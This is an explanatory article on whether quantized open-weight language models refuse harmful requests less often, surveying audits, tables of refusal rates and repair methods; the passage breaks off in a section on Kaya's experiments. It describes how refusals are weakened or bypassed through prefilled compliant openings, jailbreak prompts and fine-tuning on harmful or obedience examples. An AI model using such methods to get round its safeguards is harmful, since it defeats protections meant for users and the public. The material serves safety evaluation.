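# Quantized open-weight models that refuse less: misuse risk and responsibility

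## What are quantized open-weight models, and how do they come to refuse requests?

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine what text it produces, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Quantization shrinks such a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, commonly eight or four instead of sixteen. The smaller model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware, including laptops and phones. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every widely used large language model runs in compressed form.

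Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests. For example, a model that will explain how a lock works will normally decline to help plan a burglary. Developers usually test this behaviour at full precision (with 16-bit weights), but people often run a compressed copy that someone else made later. Ferrara complains that people apply the original's test results to the compressed copy and that hardly anyone rechecks them.

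### Weights and rounding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of that computation is multiplying numbers by the model's weights, and even a small model has billions of them. Reducing the storage for each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of distinct values it can take from 65,536 to 16.

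Sixteen values would be far too few if the whole model had to share them, so quantization software works on small blocks of weights. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out the arithmetic for one simple 4-bit format, Q4_0. A block holds 32 weights. The file stores each one as a whole number q between −8 and 7, plus a single scale factor s for the block, and recovers an approximate weight by multiplying the two:

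q = round(w ÷ s), recovered weight = s × q

Suppose the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, is −0.160. A scale of 0.160 ÷ 8 = 0.020 puts that weight exactly on the lowest level. Four of the 32 weights might then come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.020 | Stored number | Recovered weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.160 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.160 | 0 |
| 0.137 | 6.85 | 7 | 0.140 | +0.003 |
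| −0.052 | −2.60 | −3 | −0.060 | −0.008 |
| 0.009 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.009 |

Except for weights above the top level, no error exceeds half a step, here 0.010. But one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole block. If the block also contained −0.800, the step would grow to 0.100, and the second and third weights in the table would be rounded to 0.100 and −0.100. This is why smaller blocks, with more scale factors, often preserve quality better. Each added bit also cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter, by Kurt's approximation.

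When the model runs, the software expands the stored numbers and computes with the results, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation. The rounding errors remain, so the weights differ slightly from the originals. This kind of conversion uses no new training data and gives the model no new instructions.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

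| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

"4-bit" files are somewhat larger than four bits per weight would imply, because they also store scale factors and many formats keep some weights at higher precision. The README for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists sizes of 4.9 GB and 43.1 GB for the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in a popular 4-bit format that uses 4.89 bits per weight. Running a model also requires memory for the KV cache, its working record of the conversation so far. With 4-bit storage, the larger model can still run on a single 80 GB data-centre processor, and the smaller one on an ordinary laptop.

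### The common formats

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file can hold weights at many levels of compression, and each level's name describes how the weights were compressed. In Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal bit width. The K marks a family of formats that group weights into super-blocks of 256 and also quantize the scale factors. The M stands for "medium"; there is also a smaller S variant and, at some widths, a larger L. The table combines llama.cpp's measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, converted to gigabytes, with the average score Kurt measured for the model's chat version on five benchmarks.

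| Level | Bits per weight | File size | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (full precision) | 16.00 | 16.1 GB | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.5 GB | 69.41 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.6 GB | 69.23 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.7 GB | 69.36 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 GB | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 4.0 GB | 68.07 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.7 GB | 65.49 |

On this one model, benchmark scores barely change as precision is reduced to about four bits per weight, then begin to fall below that. The benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, but not refusal.

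People use the conversion methods GPTQ and AWQ mainly to make 4-bit builds that run on graphics processors. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTQ as a method that minimises the error in the reconstructed weights, using an estimate of how sensitive the model is to each change. AWQ uses the signals that flow through the model to identify the weights that matter most to them, and protects those weights. Both methods rely on a sample of calibration text, so the choice of text can affect the result.

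MXFP4 stores each weight as one of the unevenly spaced values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a power-of-two scale. Each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, so the format uses (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's related NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 and takes 4.5 bits per weight.

Readers can therefore infer little from a label such as "4-bit" about which errors a file contains. Even two Q4_K_M files of the same model can differ, since llama.cpp lets whoever makes the file supply an "importance matrix" that prioritizes accuracy for chosen weights during rounding. The useful unit of analysis is the build, meaning one quantized copy made with one method at one bit width.

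### Rounding after training, and training with rounding

Most builds come from post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The difference can be large. Xu and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen3.5-9B in MXFP4, rounding the model's intermediate signals to four bits as well as its weights. The full-precision model averaged 71.7 on their benchmarks. Post-training quantization lowered the average to 44.3 with plain rounding and 56.4 with GPTQ, while quantization-aware training lowered it to 66.0.

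Some developers now publish their own low-precision models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that went through their final training, including training to refuse, with most of their weights already in MXFP4. The card also reports safety tests, and its scores are for a model that learned to refuse at four bits. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did something similar with *Kimi K3*, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters trained for MXFP4 weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. By the memory formula, the weights occupy roughly 1.5 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits.

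Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that when a third party quantizes a model after release, people usually check only whether the copy is still capable and assume its refusals are intact. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, describes the same habit of screening for quality first and for safety later, if at all. Large companies may do the same. The model card for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, NVIDIA's 8-bit build of a Meta model, lists news articles as its calibration text and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as its evaluation.

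Safety tests of one build of a model may not cover its other builds. A developer may test at full precision and then ship a rounded copy that it never tested. Someone else may also make a smaller build of a model that its developer trained for four bits. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, for example, compresses Moonshot's model to about 2.5 bits per weight without any calibration data. Any tests Moonshot ran on its own 4-bit release were tests of different weights.

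### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict vast amounts of text, mostly does not refuse. It continues whatever text it receives, and a helpful answer is a natural continuation of a question, harmful or not. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two such base models and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B for 85.4%. The chat versions of these models did so for 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

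Developers produce that difference mainly in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and adjust the weights to make similar replies more likely. In preference training, they adjust the weights again to favour replies that people or a scoring model rate higher. OpenAI trained its open models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, which limits what the models know but does not teach them to refuse.

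Refusal training does not add a separate component to the model file. It changes the same weights that quantization rounds, and anyone who has those weights can deliberately retrain them to remove refusals.

Qi and colleagues found that the effect of refusal training was concentrated in the opening words of a reply. On their harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base models, which had no refusal training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned enough from ordinary English to complete a refusal once it was started.

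Prefilling, which means supplying the first few tokens of an answer, can also make chat models comply with harmful requests. As the researchers lengthened the supplied opening of a harmful answer, the chat models went from almost never continuing it to continuing it more than half the time. After the first few tokens, the chat models' probabilities for a harmful text were much closer to those of the base models.

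They attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write a page of bomb-making instructions and then refuse, so fine-tuning includes no examples of this. Preference training scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there is rarely a harmful opening to correct. If refusal depends on a few early token choices, slightly altering the weights might change some of them, which Kaya offers as one reason to think refusal could be sensitive to rounding.

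Those chat models date from 2023 and 2024, and the weakness is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens, summed over the reply, about three times as strongly as the standard method. The gain held between the 20th and the 100th token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at that marker clearly separates harmful text from harmless text, and the separation becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. Both are research methods, and a released model may well still have the weakness.

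### Measuring refusal

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The *compliance rate*, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share that it fulfils in whole or in part. Differences between rates are in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 80% is 10 points. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a badly damaged build may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor useful to a criminal. Kaya sorts replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and counts the first two as compliance.

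The simplest way to sort replies into refusals and non-refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot", but this misreads a reply that apologises and then helps. Most recent work uses a second language model to judge the whole reply. Kadadekar uses both methods and flags any build for which their results differ by 20 points or more. Judge models also make mistakes. In one of Kaya's tests, which prefilled the opening of each reply, the judge classed 21.1% of a model's replies as harmful, while human labellers classed 38.3% as harmful. The gap arose largely because many replies hit a length limit just as they were starting to comply. Comparing a build with its original model under the same judge is therefore more reliable than comparing percentages across papers.

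The choice of requests matters at least as much. On OpenAI's older test of non-violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe replies. On a newer set of longer, more realistic conversations, 69.2% of its replies in the corresponding category were safe.

*Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request. Testers measure it alongside refusal of harmful requests because a build that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Kaya tests for it with 250 safe prompts from the XSTest collection and 210 benign requests written in the style of attacks. Kadadekar uses the term more narrowly, for a rise in refusals that comes with a loss of quality.

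*Refusal robustness* is how well refusals hold when somebody disguises the request or alters the model. The usual test is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its test requests, 97.9% to 99.3% of gpt-oss-120b's replies stayed safe, depending on the category. Prefilling is a harsher test. Refusal rate and robustness can differ widely, as they did for the Llama chat model that produced nothing harmful when asked plainly.

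### From developer to user

Qwen3.5-4B is an example of how a model file passes from developer to converter. Alibaba's Qwen team, the developer, trained this small model and published it at 16 bits. Converters, the people and companies that make and publish quantized builds, then released their own versions. *QUASAR* (2026) lists a GPTQ build from the software company Red Hat, an AWQ build from an account named cyankiwi, an NVFP4 build from cosmicproc and a GGUF build from bartowski.

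Quantizing a model takes little effort. With llama.cpp, it means downloading the weights, converting them to GGUF and running one command, and a page on Hugging Face can do it without any set-up. The llama.cpp README recommends measuring the resulting loss of quality with perplexity and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both show how well the quantized model predicts text, but they don't test how it responds to harmful requests.

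Hugging Face is the host, the platform that stores and distributes the files. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, counted 177,691 models there in GGUF format in May 2026.

An inference provider might take the Red Hat build, run it on its own servers and sell access. Providers have a strong reason to compress models because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the newest processors do their fastest work at four bits. A provider that quantizes a model itself and publishes the result is also a converter. A deployer puts the model into something other people use, such as a customer-service assistant, either by renting it from a provider or by shipping the file inside an app. OpenAI warns that some deployers of its open models will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself. It also cautions that a provider that lets customers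 attach standing instructions to every prompt may give them a way around the model's guardrails.

The user is whoever types the request. Someone who downloads bartowski's file and runs it at home doesn't deal with a provider or deployer, so the only refusals they get are the ones the quantized weights still produce.

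## How much does quantization weaken refusals?

Researchers have measured drops in refusal rate from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. At eight bits, the change is usually small. At four bits, some builds refuse about as often as the original model, and others less than half as often.

### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

Kadadekar tested whether quantized models that still perform well also still refuse harmful requests. The audit covered 45 quantized builds of six models, which have roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The builds included GGUF files from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar compared each build with the original model or, where there was no 16-bit version to test, with the most precise copy available. Every version received the same prompts, including some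 from AdvBench, a widely used set of blunt harmful instructions.

The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. In nine builds, refusals fell by at least 10 points, while quality fell by less than 2 points or rose.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
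| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Someone who checked only quality could easily have approved all nine builds. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are among them. Two more, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The other two are the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 7B.

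Kadadekar's keyword count of refusals can differ widely from the count by a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, the gap was 65 points. The losses in the table, which Kadadekar labels "direct" refusal, appear to come from the keyword count. They can't come from the judge model's count, because the largest change in that count for any GPTQ build was 51.4 points and the table includes a loss of 68.2.

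Some builds still look seriously damaged by the judge's count, with changes of up to 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. None of the 22 GGUF builds at Q4_K_M or above changed by more than 2.7 points, though Kadadekar's combined checks still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds. At Q3_K_S the largest change was 8.2 points, so the Llama 3.2 1B build at that level would no longer reach the 10-point threshold if the judge's count replaced the keyword count. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies, and it agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that every flagged build stayed flagged, which is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figure.

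Part of the drop in refusals measured by keyword may be a change of wording, because a search for stock phrases will miss some refusals that start differently. Refusals began in more varied ways in the builds with the largest drops, and Kadadekar turned this pattern into a screening index.

The gap between Q4_K_M and the other two formats is surprising, since all three store weights at roughly four bits. Rounding may not be the only cause. Kadadekar made the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds for the audit and ran them with different software from the GGUF files, and a poor conversion recipe could have affected many of them. Compression also raised the quality score of Llama 3.2 1B by 8 points, which is odd. The audit is a good reason to test any AWQ or GPTQ build before relying on its refusals, but it doesn't show that these formats usually weaken refusals this much.

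### The effect of conversion data

Some conversion methods retrain the model on sample text in addition to rounding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested how much the choice of text matters using two older chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. At full precision, these models complied with 0.3% and 9.2% of harmful instructions from AdvBench, respectively.

They converted each model with three methods that adjust weights using examples. AQLM rounds a finished model and then fine-tunes it. LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights, and QLoRA trains a small set of additional weights on top of a quantized model. For each method the researchers supplied just ten examples, of one of three types: ordinary conversations, harmful requests with harmful answers, or inoffensive instructions with answers that teach the model to obey whatever it is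 told. These are the compliance rates for the 4-bit builds of Llama:

| Method | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Gemma followed the same pattern, with rates of 20.7% to 39.4% after ordinary conversations and 52.9% to 69.9% after the other two sets. The paper's text and table give different figures for a few of these builds, but ordinary conversations produce the lowest rates in both. A converter who used contaminated data could therefore remove most of a model's refusals without meaning to. Obedience examples are harder to catch because their instructions don't look toxic.

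Rounding probably caused only a small part of this loss. With ordinary conversations, the 8-bit builds of Llama complied with 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7% of requests, each less than 2 points below the corresponding 4-bit build. If rounding were the main cause, doubling the bits should have lowered compliance much more. Retraining is the more likely cause because, as Chen and colleagues note, earlier work had found that even slight fine-tuning can weaken a full-precision model's refusals. Rounding seems to matter more below four bits, since the three methods produced compliance rates of 40.1%, 36.9% and 82.0% at two bits.

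AWQ involves no such retraining, so it is a better test of rounding. The paper's main table lists compliance rates of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama and 0.3% for the original, but these figures come from different tests. For AWQ, the researchers varied the sampling settings, which control how readily the software picks less likely tokens, and this alone can reduce refusals. Under the same settings, the original model complied with 18.2% to 29.8% of requests. With matching settings, 4-bit AWQ raised compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama, depending on the setting, and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma.

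### Builds that hardly change

Quantization barely changed how often other AWQ and GPTQ builds refused. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantized Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in five ways and tested them on two English collections of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI. Compared with the originals, the compliance rates of the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds ranged from 0.7 percentage points lower to 2.9 higher, and those of the working 8-bit builds ranged from 1.0 lower to 2.7 higher.

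One 8-bit build, Gemma converted with a method called SmoothQuant, produced only irrelevant or meaningless text, yet the automatic classifiers scored it as complying with 100% of harmful requests. The researchers noticed this and left the build out of their later analysis, but a less careful audit could have reported it as the most dangerous model in the study.

The GPTQ build of Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse of the pattern that Kadadekar found. Its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by no more than 1.3 points on either English collection.

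Losses were larger in Korean and Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues used translated versions of the same harmful requests and recorded the share of safe replies:

| 4-bit build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | 92.9% → 93.7% | 50.9% → 45.3% | 57.1% → 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
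| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 83.3% → 80.6% | 15.2% → 9.6% | 31.9% → 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | 87.1% → 87.7% | 81.3% → 80.2% | 81.4% → 77.6% |

All six quantized builds gave fewer safe replies in both languages, and testing only in English would have missed most of the decline. Some of the lost safe replies became nonsense, which the researchers counted separately from harmful replies. Llama's refusals in Korean were already poor before quantization.

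Developers sometimes report similarly stable refusal rates for models they quantize themselves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% in an 8-bit format and 88.5% in the 4-bit format NVFP4. It complied with about 82% of harmless requests in all three. These are the developer's results on its own test suite.

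Some people also quantize the KV cache, a software setting that leaves the model file unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes a test with 12 manipulative conversations, in which the user gradually built up trust or shifted the context. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 6 of the 8 refusals it had made at 16 bits, while Mistral 7B kept all 6 of its refusals. Twelve conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that a build could pass a refusal test and then fail it after someone changes the cache setting.

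### Repairing a damaged build

Chen and colleagues also designed a repair for quantized models. They give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one, and treat the original's reply as the better of the pair. They then estimate how much each weight affects the relevant replies by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to a small change in that weight. They use preference training on these pairs to adjust only the highest-scoring weights, and store the adjustments at low precision.

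On a 4-bit build of Llama that complied with 42.2% of harmful requests, adjusting the top 60% of weights reduced the rate to 1.8%, and adjusting only the top 20% reduced it to 13.9%. Choosing weights carefully saved computing time but did little in itself for safety. On a QLoRA build, Q-resafe and ordinary preference training both reached a 2.4% compliance rate, but Q-resafe took 1.2 hours of processor time and ordinary training took 3.8. The repair was less complete after conversion with bad data. Llama's compliance rate stayed about 13 points above the original model's, and Gemma's stayed 2 to 6 points above.

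Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining. They score each weight by its effect on safety and fairness, subtract its effect on general ability, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits while AWQ compresses the rest. In their main experiments they kept 60% of the weights this way, which is expensive:

average bits per weight = 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2

By that arithmetic, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 11.2 GB for its weights, compared with about 4 GB for a plain 4-bit build. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits per weight. With that 20% protected, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4.8% of the Do-Not-Answer requests, versus 6.1% for the original model and 6.0% for plain AWQ.

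Some of the gains are larger than the proposed explanation can account for. With 60% of weights protected, the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose to 66.1% in Korean and 89.1% in Arabic, compared with 15.2% and 31.9% for the original model. Protecting weights keeps them at their original values, which should at best restore the original model's behaviour. Something else must have changed in that build, and it would be worth checking whether it also refuses more harmless requests in those languages.

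### Refusals and bias in a 27-billion-parameter model

Ferrara is much less worried about quantization's effect on refusals. In the article on audited and shipped models, Ferrara argues that quantization does the least damage in short exchanges, such as a harmful request and a refusal. The evidence comes from a longer paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), which includes tests of Qwen3.6-27B at four levels of precision. Its refusal figures are for direct harmful requests, without a jailbreak.

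| Bits per weight | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.00 | 97.9% | 33.2% | 94.7% |
| 5.24 | 97.8% | 33.0% | 95.2% |
| 2.79 | 98.4% | 33.4% | 93.4% |
| 1.13 | 97.7% | 34.0% | 87.7% |

The refusal rate is nearly constant even where general knowledge has started to decline. The last row is weaker evidence because Ferrara describes the one-bit build as based on a separate low-precision model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding. The 2.79-bit result is still notable. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, refused about 96% of harmful requests at both 4.90 and 2.22 bits per weight, though Ferrara gives no full-precision refusal rate.

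Ferrara was worried about bias. The paper uses open-ended requests in eight languages that leave room for a model to produce a stereotype, such as a landlord asking for advice about tenants who are behind on rent. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an independent judge, found stereotypes in 23.8% of Qwen's answers at 5.24 bits, 26.7% at 2.79 bits and 26.6% at 1.13 bits. These results show that a model can pass refusal tests and still produce many stereotypes. They don't show that quantization caused the stereotypes, because the test has no 16-bit figure for comparison.

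The rate rose more steadily under a smaller judge model, from 4.2% to 7.8%. A second bias test gives stronger evidence that compression matters. With Claude as the judge, the rate on that test rose from 13.5% to 23.0% as precision fell from 5.24 to 2.79 bits. Ferrara treats the increase on the main test as provisional. The evidence that refusals held up in these models is stronger than the evidence that open-ended answers got worse.

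The builds measured in the paper contained 11% to 40% more bits per weight than their labels imply, so the labels overstate how far the builds have been compressed. The article also gets this wrong, saying that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. That factor is how much smaller the builds are than the 16-bit original.

### Lost refusals and new ones

A model's refusal rate can stay stable after quantization even when many prompts switch between refusal and compliance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave the same 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after conversion to NF4, a 4-bit format. They report how many prompts changed outcome and how many of those went from refusal to compliance. They recorded only refusal and compliance as outcomes, so the rest must have gone from compliance to refusal.

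| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | +2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the lost refusals and conclude that compression systematically degrades guardrails. At four bits, however, only Gemma refused less often overall. Readers need both the number of lost refusals and the overall refusal rate, because the quantized Mistral build refuses exactly as often as the original but answers nine requests that the original declined.

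The method of counting refusals was also crude. Li and colleagues searched the first 64 tokens of each reply for words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", so a reply that gave instructions but mentioned early on that they were illegal would have counted as a refusal. Some of the apparent changes in refusal rates may therefore reflect only changes in the models' wording.

Quantization can also raise or lower a model's rate of over-refusal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of small models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. None of the changes at 8 bits was statistically significant.

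Small average effects are hard to interpret. Rounding may push borderline replies in either direction at random, or it may weaken refusals in particular. Kaya tries to distinguish the two by comparing quantized models with copies whose weights were changed in other ways by a matching amount.

### Does size protect a model?

Larger models might tolerate rounding errors better. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *MOMAT*, a paper about filtering harmful prompts on small devices. They stored the weights of two Llama 2 models at 4 bits and the activations, the signals passing through the model, at 8 bits. The table shows compliance rates on two collections of harmful requests.

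| Model | Requests | 16 bits | Quantized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 28.1% | 32.5% | +4.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Malicious Instruct | 25.0% | 28.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 9.0% | 8.3% | −0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Malicious Instruct | 21.0% | 19.0% | −2.0 |

The smaller model got slightly worse and the larger one slightly better. These changes are only a few points, in just two models, and the paper is inconsistent about the 7B model, since elsewhere it gives 28.1% and 25.0% as the rates for the *quantized* version. The starting rates are also very different from the 0.3% that Chen and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench.

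Among the newer Llama models, the smaller ones also lost more refusals. In Kadadekar's keyword counts, the 1B model lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while the 3B model lost 23 and 21. In the NF4 test, the 1B model lost five refusals and the 8B model lost two. Al Hakim and colleagues cite an audit by Kharinaev and others that also found larger models more consistent across quantization methods. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Mistral 7B lost nine refusals in the NF4 test, more than twice as many as Gemma 2 2B.

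Ferrara's results for Qwen3.6-27B fit the idea that quantization weakens refusals less in larger models, but they can't establish it. That model is also newer than most of the others, and its builds at 5.24 and 2.79 bits came from llama.cpp, whose mixed-precision formats keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Kadadekar's worst results came from AWQ and GPTQ builds of small models. None of these studies tested a large model in AWQ or GPTQ, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of quantization method. Testing 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same 27B model would help do that.

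### Results by bit width, method and size

All changes below are in percentage points relative to the original model, for requests in English. A rise in compliance is a loss of safety. Kadadekar's figures come from the judge model and show the largest change in either direction.

| Bits and method | Model size | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits: FP8, LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant | 7–8B | Compliance −1.0 to +2.7 | Al Hakim and colleagues |
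| 5 to 8 bits: GGUF | 1–7B | Refusals moved by at most 2.7 | Kadadekar |
| 4 bits: GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 1–7B | Refusals moved by at most 2.7 | Kadadekar |
| 4 bits: AWQ | 1–7B | Refusals moved by up to 56.8 | Kadadekar |
| 4 bits: GPTQ | 1–7B | Refusals moved by up to 51.4 | Kadadekar |
| 4 bits: AWQ and GPTQ | 7–8B | Compliance −0.7 to +2.9 | Al Hakim and colleagues |
| 4 bits: AWQ, varied sampling settings | 7B | Compliance +4.5 to +17.3 | Chen and colleagues |
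| 4 bits: NF4, keyword count | 1–8B | Refusals −3 to +11 | Li and colleagues, *Edge LLM Optimization* |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 7B | Compliance +3.0 to +4.4 | Li and colleagues, *MOMAT* |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 13B | Compliance −2.0 to −0.7 | Li and colleagues, *MOMAT* |
| 5.24 bits: GGUF | 27B | Refusals −0.1 | Ferrara |
| 3 bits: GGUF (Q3_K_S) | 1–7B | Refusals moved by at most 8.2 | Kadadekar |
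| 2.79 bits: GGUF | 27B | Refusals +0.5 | Ferrara |
| 2 bits: GGUF (Q2_K) | 1–7B | Refusals moved by at most 16.4 | Kadadekar |

Most of this evidence concerns models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The two largest models that the audits in the table compare with full-precision versions are a 13B and a 27B model. This leaves out the 70B class and models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. AWQ and GPTQ are untested above 8B.

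## Why do some quantized builds refuse less and others more?

Rounding changes nearly every weight in a model by a small amount. Kaya considers two possible reasons why audits of quantized models might disagree. One is that any change of that size pushes a given model in the same direction, and the audits differ because they tested different models. The other is that the effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, so two 4-bit builds of one model can behave differently. Kaya tested this in November 2026 on three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, and the results mostly favour the second explanation.

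Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, though in a private repository rather than a public registry.

### Opposite shifts in two models

The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers, whose default format takes 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya tested them in two settings. In the forced start, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, using openings from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. Kaya then measured how often the model went on to produce harmful content. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its replies from the first token.

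The table gives the change in compliance from the full-precision model to the 4-bit build, in percentage points, according to a judge model.

| Model | Forced start | Free start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 (18.0% → 24.2%) | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −10.3 (45.0% → 34.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

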